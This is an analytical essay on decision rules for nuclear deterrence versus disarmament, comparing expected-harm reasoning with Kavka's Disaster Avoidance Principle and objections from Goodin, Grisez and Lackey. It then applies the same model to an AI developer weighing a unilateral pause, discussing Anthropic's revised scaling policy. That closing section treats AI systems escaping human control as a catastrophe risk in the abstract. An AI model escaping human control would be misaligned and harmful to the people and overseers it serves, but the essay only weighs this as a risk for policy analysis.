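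The non-identity problem is a difficulty for Rendall too, because a nuclear war would also change who was born afterwards. If the survivors' descendants had lives worth living, the war would not have made them worse off. He answers that this reasoning would also excuse squandering the earth's resources, which is hard to believe, and that life after a nuclear war might not be worth living.

McMahan (2021), in *Climate Change, War, and the Non-Identity Problem*, takes a position between these two. He compares saving a 50-year-old, who will then live to 80, with ensuring that a person who will live to 80 is born instead of a different person who would live to 50. Each choice adds thirty years of life, but he thinks the reason to save the existing person is stronger. By the same reasoning, poorer lives in the distant future would still count against a war, but less than the same harm to particular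 people. They would also count less against domination, so W/D need not change much.

Rendall thinks the nuclear states should ideally disarm, but he recommends that the United States and Russia keep about 200 warheads each because of the danger of a rearmament race. He thinks 200 is plenty for deterrence, since fifteen warheads could kill as many Russians as died in the Second World War.

These cuts would mainly reduce W, the harm of a war, rather than its probability. If they reduced the deaths in a full-scale war from a billion to 100 million, expected deaths would fall unless war became at least ten times as likely. Rendall accepts that the cuts might make war somewhat more likely, but he would still prefer an earlier war that the world could recover from to a later one that it could not.

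He takes seriously the objection that large arsenals might keep the peace long enough for democracy and trade to make war obsolete, and that a failed attempt at deep cuts could interrupt that process. He replies that governments that believe this argument should be working much harder to spread democracy. In 2000 the United States spent only $16 million on direct democracy assistance to Russia.

Rendall was more willing to let Britain and France try complete disarmament. Their example might discourage other countries from building nuclear weapons, and in 2007 he found it hard to guess which rival might drive Britain and France to rearm. Russia has been a much more obvious candidate since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

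## Choosing when the probabilities can only be ranked: Kavka's principle and its critics

Every comparison so far has required figures that nobody could give with much confidence. In "Deterrence, Utility, and Rational Choice" (1980), Kavka tried to do without them. He described a superpower as choosing between a smaller risk of nuclear war and a greater risk of domination by its rival, which he treated as the lesser disaster. He thought neither expected utility nor maximin suited this choice, so he proposed the Disaster Avoidance Principle and concluded from it that nuclear deterrence is permissible on utilitarian grounds.

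### Choosing with rankings alone

Kavka called the chooser's predicament two-dimensional uncertainty, where the dimensions are probability and utility (how good or bad each outcome would be). The chooser is confident about which disasters are likelier and which are worse, but he has no reliable figures for either. He might be sure that war is worse than domination without knowing whether it is twice or a thousand times as bad.

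Expected-utility comparisons normally require figures for both the probabilities and the harms. Sometimes, though, knowing only that war is worse than domination is enough to show that disarming has the lower expected harm. But if disarming makes war even slightly less likely, that ranking can never show that keeping the weapons has the lower expected harm, because war might be bad enough to outweigh any increase in the chance of domination. A supporter of deterrence therefore needs either an upper limit on W/D, the ratio of war's harm to domination's, or a different decision rule.

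Maximin, which Lackey called minimax, compares policies only by their worst outcomes. It therefore ignores even the ranking of the probabilities, one of the few things Kavka's chooser knows.

The Disaster Avoidance Principle makes use of the probabilities. Under two-dimensional uncertainty, Kavka held, it is rational to choose the option that "minimizes the probability of disaster occurrence", as McMahan quotes him. In the notation used so far, one should keep the weapons if:

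w1 + d1 < w2 + d2

Adding the probabilities treats the two disasters as mutually exclusive. If Americans revolted against Soviet control and the revolt ended in nuclear war, both disasters would have happened and the sum would count that case twice. The exact chance of at least one disaster is w + d minus the chance of both. The error can't exceed the smaller of the two probabilities, so it matters only when the totals for the two policies are close.

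In his 1987 book, Kavka assumed that utilitarian reasons override other moral reasons whenever a great deal of utility is at stake, even if nobody can calculate reliable expected utilities, as long as the possible outcomes differ enormously. In those cases the Disaster Avoidance Principle, rather than expected utility, could determine which act the utilitarian reasons favour. He limited the assumption to acts with at most a small risk of leading the agent to do something inherently evil, such as deliberately killing innocent people. It therefore applies to a state that really intends to retaliate only if the chance of having to carry out the threat is small.

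### One case under two rules

Suppose, with invented figures, that the probabilities over thirty years are as follows:

| | War | Domination | Either disaster | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the weapons | 5% | 1% | 6% | 94% |
| Give them up | 1% | 25% | 26% | 74% |

Kavka's principle favours keeping the weapons, because the chance of disaster is 6 per cent with them and 26 per cent without them. Disarming lowers the chance of war by 4 percentage points but raises the chance of domination by 24, so expected value favours disarming if war is more than six times (24/4) as bad as domination.

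The next table gives the expected harm of each policy on a scale where certain domination would be 100.

| War compared with domination | Keep the weapons | Give them up |
|---|---|---|
| Equally bad | 6 | 26 |
| 3 times as bad | 16 | 28 |
| 6 times as bad | 31 | 31 |
| 15 times as bad | 76 | 40 |
| 100 times as bad | 501 | 125 |

The top row matches Kavka's totals. The expected-harm comparison reduces to his formula when W and D are equal, so following his principle amounts to choosing as if war and domination were equally bad. In the earlier illustration with invented populations, war was about three to seven times as bad as domination for people already alive, a range that includes the break-even ratio of six.

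Kavka's principle does have an advantage for someone who distrusts his own estimates. In this example keeping the weapons has the lower total unless w1 is above 25 per cent or d2 is below 5 per cent, so the estimates can be far off without changing the answer. Expected value is much more sensitive to errors. If war is ten times as bad as domination, lowering w1 from 5 to 3 per cent changes the better choice from disarming to keeping the weapons. Projected over thirty years, the expert survey estimates for a nuclear catastrophe somewhere in the world run from 1.4 to 7 per cent, a range that includes both values.

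But maximin is even less sensitive to errors in the probabilities, and that doesn't make it a good rule. Not knowing W/D is also a poor reason for treating it as 1. Suppose the chooser thinks there is a 90% chance that war is twice as bad as domination and a 10% chance that it is fifty times as bad. The average W/D is 6.8, so disarming has the lower expected harm even though war is probably only twice as bad. Kavka could fairly object that his chooser doesn't have figures like 90%. But a chooser who has no idea how likely it is that war is fifty times as bad has no reason to ignore the possibility.

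### McMahan's reply

McMahan had compared the two policies by how likely each disaster was. He anticipated the objection that the chance of escaping both disasters matters too, and he took Kavka's principle as its main version.

Kavka assumed that Soviet domination of a disarmed America (d2) was more likely than war under deterrence (w1). McMahan thought this was very much open to doubt. He also pointed out that it would not be enough even if true, because each policy's total chance of disaster includes both war and domination. Kavka needs a second assumption, that war after disarmament (w2) is at least as likely as domination under deterrence (d1). Without it, rankings alone do not show which policy has the lower chance of disaster.

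Suppose that disarming makes war less likely and domination more likely. Ignoring ties, there are then six possible orders for the four probabilities:

| Order, most likely first | Policy with the lower chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| d2, w1, w2, d1 | Keep the weapons |
| d2, w1, d1, w2 | Depends on the figures |
| d2, d1, w1, w2 | Depends on the figures |
| w1, d2, d1, w2 | Give them up |
| w1, d2, w2, d1 | Depends on the figures |
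| w1, w2, d2, d1 | Depends on the figures |

Kavka's assumption that d2 is larger than w1 leaves the first three rows, and only the top row gives his conclusion.

McMahan thought it "not implausible" that d1 was larger than w2, which would rule out the top row. He had argued that war after disarmament was very unlikely, and supporters of deterrence such as the strategist Paul Nitze had warned that the Soviets might coerce even an armed America. This matters because the principle can favour either policy under the order in the second row. If d2 is 25 per cent, w1 is 5, d1 is 2 and w2 is 1, the totals are 7 per cent with the weapons and 26 per cent without them, so the principle favours deterrence. If d2 is 6 per cent, w1 is 5, d1 is 4 and w2 is 1, the totals are 9 per cent with the weapons and 7 per cent without them, so it favours disarmament.

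McMahan's point is correct, but it matters only when d2 and w1 are fairly close. If d2 is 25 per cent, w1 is 5 per cent and w2 is 1 per cent, disarming has the lower total probability of disaster only if domination under deterrence is more than 21 per cent likely, and hardly anyone believed it was. Kavka can therefore reply that the order of the two smallest probabilities doesn't matter if domination of a disarmed America is *far* more likely than war under deterrence.

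That reply requires more than a ranking, though. A chooser might be confident that domination after disarming is likelier than rolling a six with one die, and that war under deterrence is less likely than rolling a double six with two. He has then put rough figures on both probabilities, about 17 per cent and 3 per cent. He could then try to put a rough figure on W/D too, and if he did, he would no longer need a rule for people who can only rank. The principle is useful only to someone who knows enough about the probabilities to compare the totals but too little about the harms to say whether W/D is above the break-even ratio.

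That may have been a reasonable description of people in 1980, who had some sense of how dangerous the Soviet Union was but very little idea how to compare its rule with the death of hundreds of millions. But Kavka's principle also requires confidence in the ranking, and Kavka and McMahan disagreed about whether d2 was larger than w1. A government that listened to both might have no confident ranking, and then the principle would not apply.

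McMahan preferred his own rule, premise 6 of his argument. Under this rule, a rise in the chance of the lesser disaster is acceptable if it is not significantly greater than the fall in the chance of the worse one. He claimed only that using his rule was at least as plausible as using Kavka's.

The two rules conflict less often than one might expect. Kavka's formula favours keeping the weapons whenever disarming would lower the chance of war by less than it would raise the chance of domination (w1 − w2 < d2 − d1). Suppose disarming lowers the chance of war by 4 percentage points. If the chance of domination rises by 3 points, both rules favour disarming. If it rises by 5, Kavka's principle favours keeping the weapons and McMahan's presumably still favours disarming. If it rises by 24, McMahan's rule no longer recommends disarming, and he would need to argue from how much worse war is than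 domination. So the two men disagreed about deterrence mainly because they disagreed about the probabilities.

### What counts as a disaster

Lackey apparently thought Kavka's principle favoured disarmament. The explanation in Knowt's study guide is that disarming could reduce the odds of global nuclear conflict, although one has to weigh this against the possibility of attack by a nuclear power.

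Whether he was right depends on which events count as disasters. If only full-scale nuclear war counts, disarming has the lower chance of disaster as long as it makes such a war less likely. But a Soviet attack that killed ten million Americans would surely be a disaster too. If it counts, Lackey's factor of fifteen no longer supports disarming, because the principle ignores how large a disaster is. With a 2 per cent chance of full-scale war under deterrence, disarming had fewer expected deaths as long as the chance of a one-sided attack was below 30 per cent. Under Kavka's principle, with everything else the same, that limit falls to 2 per cent.

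Domination raises a similar problem, because it could mean anything from military occupation to the kind of deference that Finland showed Moscow. In the example, disarming carries a 25 per cent chance of domination. Suppose that 22 of those 25 percentage points cover outcomes in which the United States keeps its elections but defers to the Soviet Union abroad. Someone who does not consider this a disaster would put the total chance of disaster at 1 + 3 = 4 per cent for disarming, compared with 5 or 6 per cent for keeping the weapons. The principle would then favour disarming, even though the probability of each outcome is unchanged. Expected value handles this better, since one can count mild domination as a small harm without deciding whether it is a disaster.

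The principle also gives no weight to consequences that fall short of disaster. McMahan mentioned benefits of disarming unrelated to war or domination, including less nuclear waste, a lower risk of serious nuclear accidents and an end to the threat nuclear weapons posed to civil liberties. On a strict reading of Kavka's principle, none of these could make up for even a tiny increase in the chance of disaster.

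Later philosophers have discussed this problem in connection with the precautionary principle, the idea that we should guard against grave harms even when we are unsure how likely they are. *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* notes that most people who defend it as a decision rule accept some trade-offs between catastrophic risks and chances of ordinary goods, to avoid absolutism. Accepting such trade-offs would make Kavka's principle more plausible too. But it would also require judging how much a given reduction in the chance of disaster is worth, and the principle was meant to work without quantitative judgements about value.

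Restricting the rule to cases of severe uncertainty may not help. The philosopher Martin Peterson showed that certain precise versions of the precautionary principle are inconsistent with other criteria for making decisions. Some people replied that his results do not apply when we can't assign probabilities or compare values, which is where they think precaution belongs. *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* extends the results to those cases. Kavka's principle differs from those Peterson examined, but a version that always put lowering the chance of disaster first would probably face a similar difficulty.

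### Disasters of very different sizes

The principle is most reasonable when the disasters are about equally bad. If the owner of a limited company will lose the same investment whether the company fails owing one million dollars or ten million, she can sensibly choose the plan with the lowest chance of failure. The principle would suit her creditors less well, because they would care a great deal about the size of the debt.

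An American who cared only about his country's freedom could reason like the owner. If, as McMahan thought likely, neither war nor domination would leave that freedom intact, a 94 per cent chance of avoiding both is better than a 74 per cent chance. A utilitarian has to reason more like the creditors, because he must count everyone who would die, including people in the Soviet Union and in neutral countries. This is awkward for Kavka, who used the principle to argue that deterrence is permissible on utilitarian grounds.

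The difficulty is greatest when one of the disasters is human extinction. Suppose that keeping the weapons carries a 5 per cent chance of a war that kills everyone and a 1 per cent chance of domination, while disarming removes the chance of war but makes domination 7 per cent likely. The total chance of disaster is 6 per cent with the weapons and 7 per cent without them, so the principle favours keeping them. Humanity would then accept a 5 per cent risk of extinction to reduce the risk of domination by 6 percentage points, even though later generations might outlive domination. Expected value favours disarming if war is more than 1.2 times as bad as domination, and even someone who cannot measure either disaster can be confident that extinction is worse than temporary domination by more than that.

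The principle is easier to defend if a full-scale war would almost certainly leave most of humanity alive. Someone who believes that domination would involve nuclear strikes on several cities, followed by generations of repression, might judge the two disasters close enough in size to treat them alike. They still have to make that judgement before they can rely on the principle.

One could try to avoid measuring the harms by treating the worst of them as infinitely bad. Vick (1983), in *Some Thoughts on Deterrence*, doubted that conventional expected-value calculations worked well outside finance. He suggested that boundary conditions such as negative infinity came closer to how people actually make decisions.

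If war is infinitely bad and each policy carries some chance of it, both policies have an expected value of negative infinity, so expected value does not favor either. One could break the tie by choosing the policy with the lower chance of war. In the worked example that means disarming, even if domination were certain. If domination is also infinitely bad, the same way of breaking the tie leads back to Kavka's principle and to keeping the weapons. The choice therefore still depends on whether domination belongs in the same category as nuclear war.

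### When war is no longer unlikely

Kavka accepted that his principle loses much of its force if nuclear war under deterrence is likely. In that case, he wrote, avoiding disaster is "a rather forlorn hope", and it becomes far more important to keep the disaster as small as possible. He thought the chance of war was low. McMahan thought the chance was significant and took this as another reason to prefer his own rule, although he accepted that Kavka's might be reasonable if disarming made domination almost certain.

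Whether war counts as unlikely also depends on how long a period is considered. Joseph Nye argued that Russian roulette with a hundred-chamber pistol is very different from the game with six chambers. Rendall agreed, but only for someone who plays a few times. He compared deterrence to playing every day for decades.

Suppose again that a disarmed America has a one-time 25 per cent chance of being dominated, and that d1 and w2 stay at 1 per cent each however long the period. Kavka's principle then favours disarming once the cumulative chance of war under deterrence passes 25 per cent. This takes 29 years at Rendall's guess of 1 per cent a year for the Cold War, and about 168 years at the worked example's rate of about 0.17 per cent a year (5 per cent in thirty years). So two people who accept the principle and agree on a yearly risk of 1 per cent will reach opposite conclusions if one plans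 for ten years and the other for fifty.

If the danger of domination also returns every year, a longer period may never reverse the ranking. For example, if the yearly chance of war under deterrence is 1 per cent and the yearly chance of domination after disarming is 2 per cent, keeping the weapons has the lower chance of disaster over any period, ignoring the two smaller probabilities. But over a century, the chance of war is still 63 per cent if America keeps its weapons, compared with an 87 per cent chance of domination if it disarms. Disaster is then likely under either policy, and by Kavka's own account it matters more which disaster would be worse, and by how much.

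## Objections to letting expected deaths decide

Kavka's principle required probabilities to be ranked but not measured. The political theorist Robert Goodin doubted that anyone could even rank them. In "Nuclear Disarmament as a Moral Certainty" (1985), later reprinted in *Utilitarianism as a Public Philosophy*, he argued that a government should ask whether its policy leaves full-scale nuclear war possible, not how likely the policy makes it.

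### Asking only what is possible

Goodin thought the most anyone could claim for deterrence was that it would probably work, and that relying on this meant "playing the odds without knowing the odds". He saw no reliable source for a probability of nuclear war. Thirty-five years of peace were too short a record to learn from, and a state trying to learn by trial and error may not survive its first mistake. Theories about how wars start conflicted even on whether cruise missiles, space-based defences and the spread of nuclear weapons made war more or less likely. Personal estimates were no better, since psychologists had found that people judge probabilities badly and don't realise how badly.

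Goodin proposed sorting outcomes into impossible, possible and certain. On this view, other things being equal, a policy that makes full-scale nuclear war impossible is better than one that leaves it possible, however unlikely. He thought this approach was right when the harm is so large that any chance of it is intolerable, or when we can reliably judge which outcomes a policy makes possible but not how likely they are. He did not recommend it for ordinary decisions.

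Goodin argued that the United States could rule out a full-scale nuclear war by giving up its nuclear weapons, even if the Soviet Union kept its own, provided that the United States kept only defensive conventional forces. He could think of no credible way for a minimally rational Soviet government to end up launching an all-out attack on such a country, because a conqueror does not want to destroy what he hopes to seize. He accepted that the Soviets might use a few weapons for blackmail or to stop the Americans from rearming. He also assumed that the world had only two very large arsenals, so that scrapping one would leave only one.

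Several people challenged Goodin at a conference in Aspen. Lackey said that by the same logic we should remove every potentially lethal object from our homes. Goodin replied that we have long experience of living with household objects such as carving knives, so we can estimate how likely they are to become murder weapons. The historian Marc Trachtenberg pointed out that if war had broken out around 1950, the United States would almost certainly have dropped every bomb it had on the Soviet Union. Goodin answered that the Americans had planned to do this only if Soviet forces overran Europe, and that a state with purely defensive forces could not provoke an attack in that way.

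The reply about carving knives also answers part of Narveson's argument in *Getting on the Road to Peace* (1985), which criticised military planners for preparing against the worst an enemy could do. Narveson asked whether he should shoot his good friend Bill now, in case Bill turned into a homicidal maniac. We have plenty of evidence about Bill, so Goodin could agree that the bare possibility of his becoming a maniac doesn't matter.

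Rearmament is a more serious problem for Goodin. He conceded that a mad or genocidal ruler might destroy a disarmed country, but thought the Americans would recognise the threat early enough to rearm. The strategist Colin Gray objected that we are bad at predicting crazy leaders, and that rebuilding a country's defences might take a decade or more. Goodin answered that no leader could start a holocaust on his first day in office, and that quicker measures might be enough to deter him.

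But Goodin needs rearmament to be possible for one part of his argument and impossible for another. If the United States can rearm in time to face a genocidal ruler, it can also rearm in an ordinary crisis, so full-scale war remains possible after disarmament. If it can't rearm in time, it has no answer to the genocidal ruler. When full-scale war is possible under both policies, we can only tell which is safer by comparing probabilities.

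He rejected the excuse of a state that strikes first and then blames its enemy for retaliating. He wrote that the state should have taken the retaliation into account if it could have foreseen it. A government that disarms can also foresee rearmament, so the same reasoning would count against him if he said that a later government was responsible for the decision to rearm.

His test for impossibility also depends on the kind of judgement he distrusts. To say that no credible series of events leads to an all-out Soviet attack, he has to rely on a theory about what governments want, but he has just dismissed theories about the causes of war because there were too many and they disagreed.

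Goodin allowed a government to weigh avoiding nuclear war against other goals, such as avoiding tyranny. He claimed that disarming is still the better choice if avoiding full-scale war is at least as important as all the competing goals together. In his view, disarming completely achieves the goal of avoiding such a war and leaves conventional forces to protect the other goals, while keeping the weapons can at best achieve only those other goals. This reasoning treats deterrence as a complete failure to avoid war even if the chance of war is one in a million and no war ever comes.

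Unreliable probabilities don't always prevent a comparison of expected deaths. With Lackey's factor of fifteen, someone who is sure only that the chance of full-scale war under deterrence is above 7 per cent can conclude that disarming has fewer expected deaths, as long as disarming rules such a war out. If they can put the chance only between 0.1 and 10 per cent, they can't tell which policy has fewer expected deaths unless they are confident that the chance of a one-sided attack after disarming is below 1.5 per cent. Goodin is right about people who can't tell, but they have no more reason to trust a calculation that favours disarming than one that favours deterrence.

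### Harms without a common scale

The Catholic philosophers John Finnis, Joseph Boyle and Germain Grisez thought better probabilities would not help, because nobody can weigh nuclear war against Soviet domination. They began *Nuclear Deterrence, Morality and Realism* (1987) in the spring of 1984. According to *Governmental Killing*, an account of Grisez's work, they felt that the American Catholic bishops had avoided the moral issue in their 1983 letter on war and peace.

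In *The Moral Implications of a Nuclear Deterrent*, Grisez (1982) had already denied that any scale exists for weighing life under communist rule against death. He wrote that people who claim to weigh them choose first and then call their choice the lesser evil.

The three men defended a more general argument, which they returned to in *Incoherence and Consequentialism (or Proportionalism)* (1990). Suppose someone has two job offers. If one has everything the other has and pays better, nothing attracts him to the other, so he has no real choice to make. If he is torn, each job must offer something the other lacks. They would say that there is then no single measure of good on which one job scores higher. They held that all morally significant choices are like this, so the rule "choose the greater good" cannot guide such choices.

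But people are sometimes torn between options even when they know which is better. A smoker can be sure that quitting would be better for him and still light a cigarette. We can also compare some very different harms without a common unit. Nearly everyone would prefer a week of Soviet rule in which nobody died to a war that killed 150 million people, and would prefer a war that killed ten people to the permanent enslavement of humanity. In many cases between these extremes, a thoughtful person can't say which harm is worse.

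This makes W/D, the ratio of war's harm to domination's, a wide range instead of a single number. Someone who can say only that war is between 2 and 50 times as bad as domination can still choose a policy if the break-even ratio is 1.5 or 60, but not if it is 6, as it was in the example used to test Kavka's principle. The objection is weaker against Lackey's factor of fifteen, which compares deaths with deaths.

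People who weigh the harms may be letting the estimates affect their decision, not only justifying a choice they have already made. For example, someone might favour disarming if the chance of war were 8 per cent but favour keeping the weapons if it were 1 per cent.

A government that refuses to weigh the harms still has to choose, because keeping its missiles is also a policy. Grisez and his co-authors replace weighing with a rule against ever intending to kill the innocent, meaning people who take no part in fighting or other violent injustice. Grisez compared a nuclear-armed state to a terrorist who will set off a bomb if his demands are not met. The terrorist may hope that nobody dies, but he is willing to kill.

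Grisez holds that aiming the missiles at military bases would not remove this intention if the threat works by making the enemy fear millions of deaths. In his view, a secret decision by the president never to fire would not remove it either. The president would deserve credit for that decision, but the public policy would still commit everyone who sustained it to the killing.

Grisez had no doubt that if the United States disarmed, the Soviet Union would reduce it and other Western countries to puppets. He also thought the Soviet Union would fight terribly destructive wars, if necessary, to dominate rivals such as China. His estimate of d2, the chance of domination after disarming, was therefore higher than McMahan's. He still thought the United States had to disarm, and he preferred the slogan "Better anything than mortal sin" to "better red than dead."

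The drawback of such a rule is clearest in Lackey's example of the Retaliation Machine. In one version, the machine cuts expected deaths from 9 million to 1 million, but the rule still forbids a state to build it if it threatens innocent people. Anyone who accepts the rule has to believe that avoiding a murderous intention is worth 8 million expected deaths. McMahan also opposed deterrence, but in *Deterrence and Deontology* he rejected the argument that it is wrong because of the intention behind it.

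The prohibition also leaves much of the decision open. The New York Review of Books quotes the book's claim that common morality both requires the West to oppose the Soviets and forbids it to intend to kill innocents. A state that accepts both requirements must decide how to defend itself without a nuclear deterrent. *Nuclear Deterrence, Morality, and Realism/A Fighting Chance*, a review of the book, criticises it for never examining the forces it admits a state could still use for deterrence or defence. To choose between a larger army and a territorial militia, a government would have to compare their likely results, including how many people each might save and how much freedom each might protect.

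### Who carries the risk

A total of expected deaths also does not show who would die. Lackey relied on such a total in 1982, but in *Immoral Risks* he later asked whether states may impose the risk of nuclear war on people who never accepted it.

In his example of the dictator's two lotteries, one certain death is equivalent to a 1 per cent chance of a hundred deaths only because the same hundred prisoners face both lotteries. If the first lottery killed one of the prisoners and the second carried a 1 per cent chance of killing a hundred people in another town, the expected deaths would still be equal, but the prisoners would much prefer the second lottery and the townspeople the first.

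The same thing happens at the break-even point in the earlier illustration. Keeping the weapons carried a 2 per cent chance of a war that killed 75 million people on each side, and disarming carried a 30 per cent chance of an attack that killed 10 million Americans. Both came to 3 million expected deaths. The next table converts these into risks for each person, using mid-1980s populations and the added assumption that the full-scale war causes a nuclear winter that kills 200 million people, all in countries without nuclear weapons.

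| Chance of being killed | Keep the weapons | Give them up |
|---|---|---|
| Each American | 0.64% | 1.28% |
| Each Soviet citizen | 0.55% | none |
| Each person in a country without nuclear weapons | 0.12% | none |

Disarming doubles the risk to each American and removes it for everyone else. The nuclear winter adds 4 million expected deaths to the total for deterrence, all in countries without nuclear weapons.

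Lackey counted 1.617 billion people, or 33 per cent of the world's population, in the five states practising deterrence in 1985. The other two-thirds lived with a risk they had not taken on. His count excluded India, which had tested a nuclear device in 1974 but had no way to deliver a weapon.

The 33 per cent is only a rough measure of consent. More than three-fifths of the people it counts were Chinese, and neither they nor Soviet citizens could vote their governments out. The United States, Britain and France together had only 7 per cent of the world's population. But many people outside the five states had accepted American protection. NATO's other members and Japan had about 8 per cent of the world's population. Lackey noted, however, that opposition to the new missiles was growing in Belgium and the Netherlands, and that a vocal minority opposed them in West Germany.

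Drivers also put other people at risk without asking them, and few of us think driving is wrong. Lackey compared driving with nuclear deterrence by supposing that American drivers kill 20,000 people a year and that a nuclear winter would kill 200 million people outside the United States. Driving would take 10,000 years to kill as many. By expected deaths, deterrence is therefore at least as safe as driving only if the yearly chance of nuclear winter is 1 in 10,000 or less.

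This comparison has the fault that the lotteries illustrate, because the two groups at risk differ greatly in size. The 20,000 deaths fall on 234 million Americans, and the 200 million on about 4.7 billion people abroad. The risk to each person is the same in both groups when the yearly chance of nuclear winter is about 1 in 500. If that chance is 1 per cent, deterrence would be about five times as dangerous to each foreigner as driving was to each American, but at 0.05 per cent it would be only a quarter as dangerous. So Lackey's case is much weaker if we care about each person's risk than if we care about total expected deaths.

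However, people at risk from drivers usually drive too, or at least benefit from the roads. The legal scholar George Fletcher argued that imposing a risk is fair when the victim can impose a similar one in return. Lackey pointed out that non-nuclear countries could not impose a similar risk on the nuclear states, which were making every effort to keep it that way. But reciprocity can't be all that fairness requires here, because if every country had nuclear weapons, the risks would be mutual but probably much larger.

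Lackey called it frivolous to suggest that the United States had given other countries something in return by never starting a preventive war. He compared this to giving a driver credit for not driving drunk. A better reply is that deterrence may protect people abroad from Soviet domination or a conventional world war. If so, disarming would impose risks on them too, and the table leaves those risks out. West Germans could reasonably complain if the United States gave up its weapons without consulting them.

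Goodin's doubts about probabilities and Grisez's doubts about a common scale count equally against calculations for either policy. The rules they offered instead favour disarming, though Goodin's does so only if the disarmed state could not rearm. The distribution of risk also favours disarming if it is wrong to expose outsiders to a war they did not choose and disarming would not expose them to comparable dangers. It can favour deterrence if a government owes more to its own citizens than to outsiders. In the example, if only American deaths count, the United States should keep its weapons if the chance of a one-sided attack exceeds 15 per cent. That threshold rises to 30 per cent if Soviet deaths count equally, and to 70 per cent if the deaths of nuclear winter's victims do too.

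## The same calculation for one AI developer considering a pause

Companies that build the most capable AI systems face a similar choice. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, says AI will bring great benefits but also serious risks, including the loss of human control over it. A company that shares this worry could stop developing more capable systems without waiting for its rivals. Such a unilateral pause would remove one source of danger, but the rivals that carried on might be less careful.

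The worst outcome here is a catastrophe in which some developer's system kills a very large number of people or permanently escapes human control. The lesser one is that a less careful rival comes to lead the field. Let w1 and d1 be the probabilities of these outcomes if the company carries on, and w2 and d2 their probabilities if it pauses. Pausing then has the lower expected harm on the same condition as disarming:

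(w1 − w2) × W > (d2 − d1) × D

People fear a careless rival's lead largely because it would make a catastrophe more likely. That danger is already part of w2, so to avoid counting it twice, D should cover only the other harms of the rival's lead, such as more crime committed with poorly guarded models.

### What a pause adds and removes

Full-scale nuclear war needs two armed sides, so a state that disarms removes most of the danger unless it rearms. An AI catastrophe needs only one developer. How much a pause lowers the risk, if it does, depends on five quantities:

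- h is the chance of a catastrophe caused by the company's own systems if it carries on.
- f is the fraction of h that a pause really removes. The rest passes to a follower who builds similar systems later.
- m is the chance that rivals match the pause with restraint of their own.
- R is the further fall in the chance of catastrophe if they do.
- k is the rise in that chance because the paused company loses influence on how others build AI.

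Together they give:

w1 − w2 = f × h + m × R − k

Pausing therefore makes a catastrophe less likely if f × h + m × R is greater than k.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the total chance of catastrophe is 8 per cent, of which the company's own systems account for 3 points. A pause removes a tenth of those 3 points, matching by other developers would remove another 4 points, and the company's loss of influence adds 0.7. Without matching, the pause raises the risk by 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points. The pause therefore breaks even when the chance of matching is 0.4 / 4 = 10 per cent.

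The next table keeps h at 3 per cent and R at 4 per cent. A pause lowers the risk if the chance of matching is higher than the entry shown.

| Risk added by lost influence (k) | Pause removes none of h | A tenth | Three-tenths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 5% | no matching needed | no matching needed |
| 0.7% | 17.5% | 10% | no matching needed |
| 1.5% | 37.5% | 30% | 15% |
| 3% | 75% | 67.5% | 52.5% |

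A company loses less influence if its rivals pause too. If k applies only when they don't, the break-even chance in the example falls from 10 to 8.5 per cent. A matching pause is harder to get from several rivals. If R requires three companies to hold back and each decides independently, each must be about 46 per cent likely to hold back for there to be a 10 per cent chance that all three do. But their decisions probably aren't independent, since each company has more reason to hold back once the others have.

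The value of f depends on the period it covers. During a one-year pause the company adds little new danger, so over that year f may be close to 1. If it then builds the same systems in the same way, it has only delayed the risk, and over ten years f is close to zero. The benefit lasts only if something improves in the meantime, such as researchers' understanding of how to control the next systems.

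### Why Anthropic no longer promises to pause alone

Anthropic used to promise not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, whatever other developers did. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect in February 2026, dropped that promise. The company argued that the total risk depends on several developers. If one paused while others went ahead without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the more careful companies could no longer do useful safety work. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models", as Firstpost reports.

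In the terms above, Anthropic is arguing that f is small and k is large. But it claims only that a lone pause *could* make the world less safe, which is true whenever k might be greater than f × h + m × R. To show that a lone pause probably would, Anthropic would need at least rough estimates of these terms, and the policy gives none.

Amodei's essay offers some support for a large k. He argues that when many actors can build powerful AI, the danger depends heavily on how they build it, including how carefully they train and test their models. If that is right, it matters whether a careful company has any influence. But one of the choices he lists is whether to hold a model back when something looks wrong, so his argument doesn't imply that a company should always keep going.

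The claim about safety research depends on how long the pause lasts. A paused company can move staff and computing power from building new models to studying the ones it already has. It might do more safety research than before for a few months, but after several years its models would be out of date, and its findings might no longer apply to the systems everyone else was using.

*Promising* to pause faces a separate objection. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, explains that under the old policy, declaring a model dangerous could trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause. Anthropic therefore had an incentive not to declare a model dangerous. This is a good objection to a rule that lets a company decide when its own rule applies, but it has little bearing on whether pausing would reduce the risk once the danger is clear.

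Anthropic still says it will delay development in two situations. The first is when it has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when there is strong evidence that all the competitors with such models can make a strong case for safety. It will then delay until its own protections at least match theirs.

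In both cases, rivals pose relatively little risk to a developer that pauses, because they are either far behind or already careful. Neither case covers a pause meant to persuade careless rivals to hold back, so the policy's commitments barely depend on m. Anthropic does hope to influence others by example, and says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first one. But adopting a framework is a much smaller sacrifice for a company than stopping work.

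The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, accepts that Anthropic was right to admit the change openly, but he thinks it broke promises that people had relied on. He argues that this makes future trust harder, both between companies and between companies and governments. If so, dropping the promise lowered m for later pauses, because rivals who doubt that a company will keep to its pause have less reason to join it. It may also have lowered the influence that k measures. Anthropic could answer that breaking the promise later, under pressure, would have done more damage.

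### How much room a lead gives

The best argument for pausing alone applies to a developer with a clear lead. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries, a leader and a follower six months behind, during an 18-month "takeoff". The takeoff begins when AI can automate the engineering of AI systems and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, the chance of catastrophe is 80 per cent if both countries race, but 29 per cent if the leader pauses for a year and puts its research computing power into safety.

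The follower takes twelve months to catch up, although it is only six months behind, because most of its progress comes from copying the leader. Suppose copying closes a fraction δ of the remaining gap G each month, while the follower's own research closes a fixed amount a. Once the leader stops, the follower catches up after

(1/δ) × ln(1 + δG/a) months.

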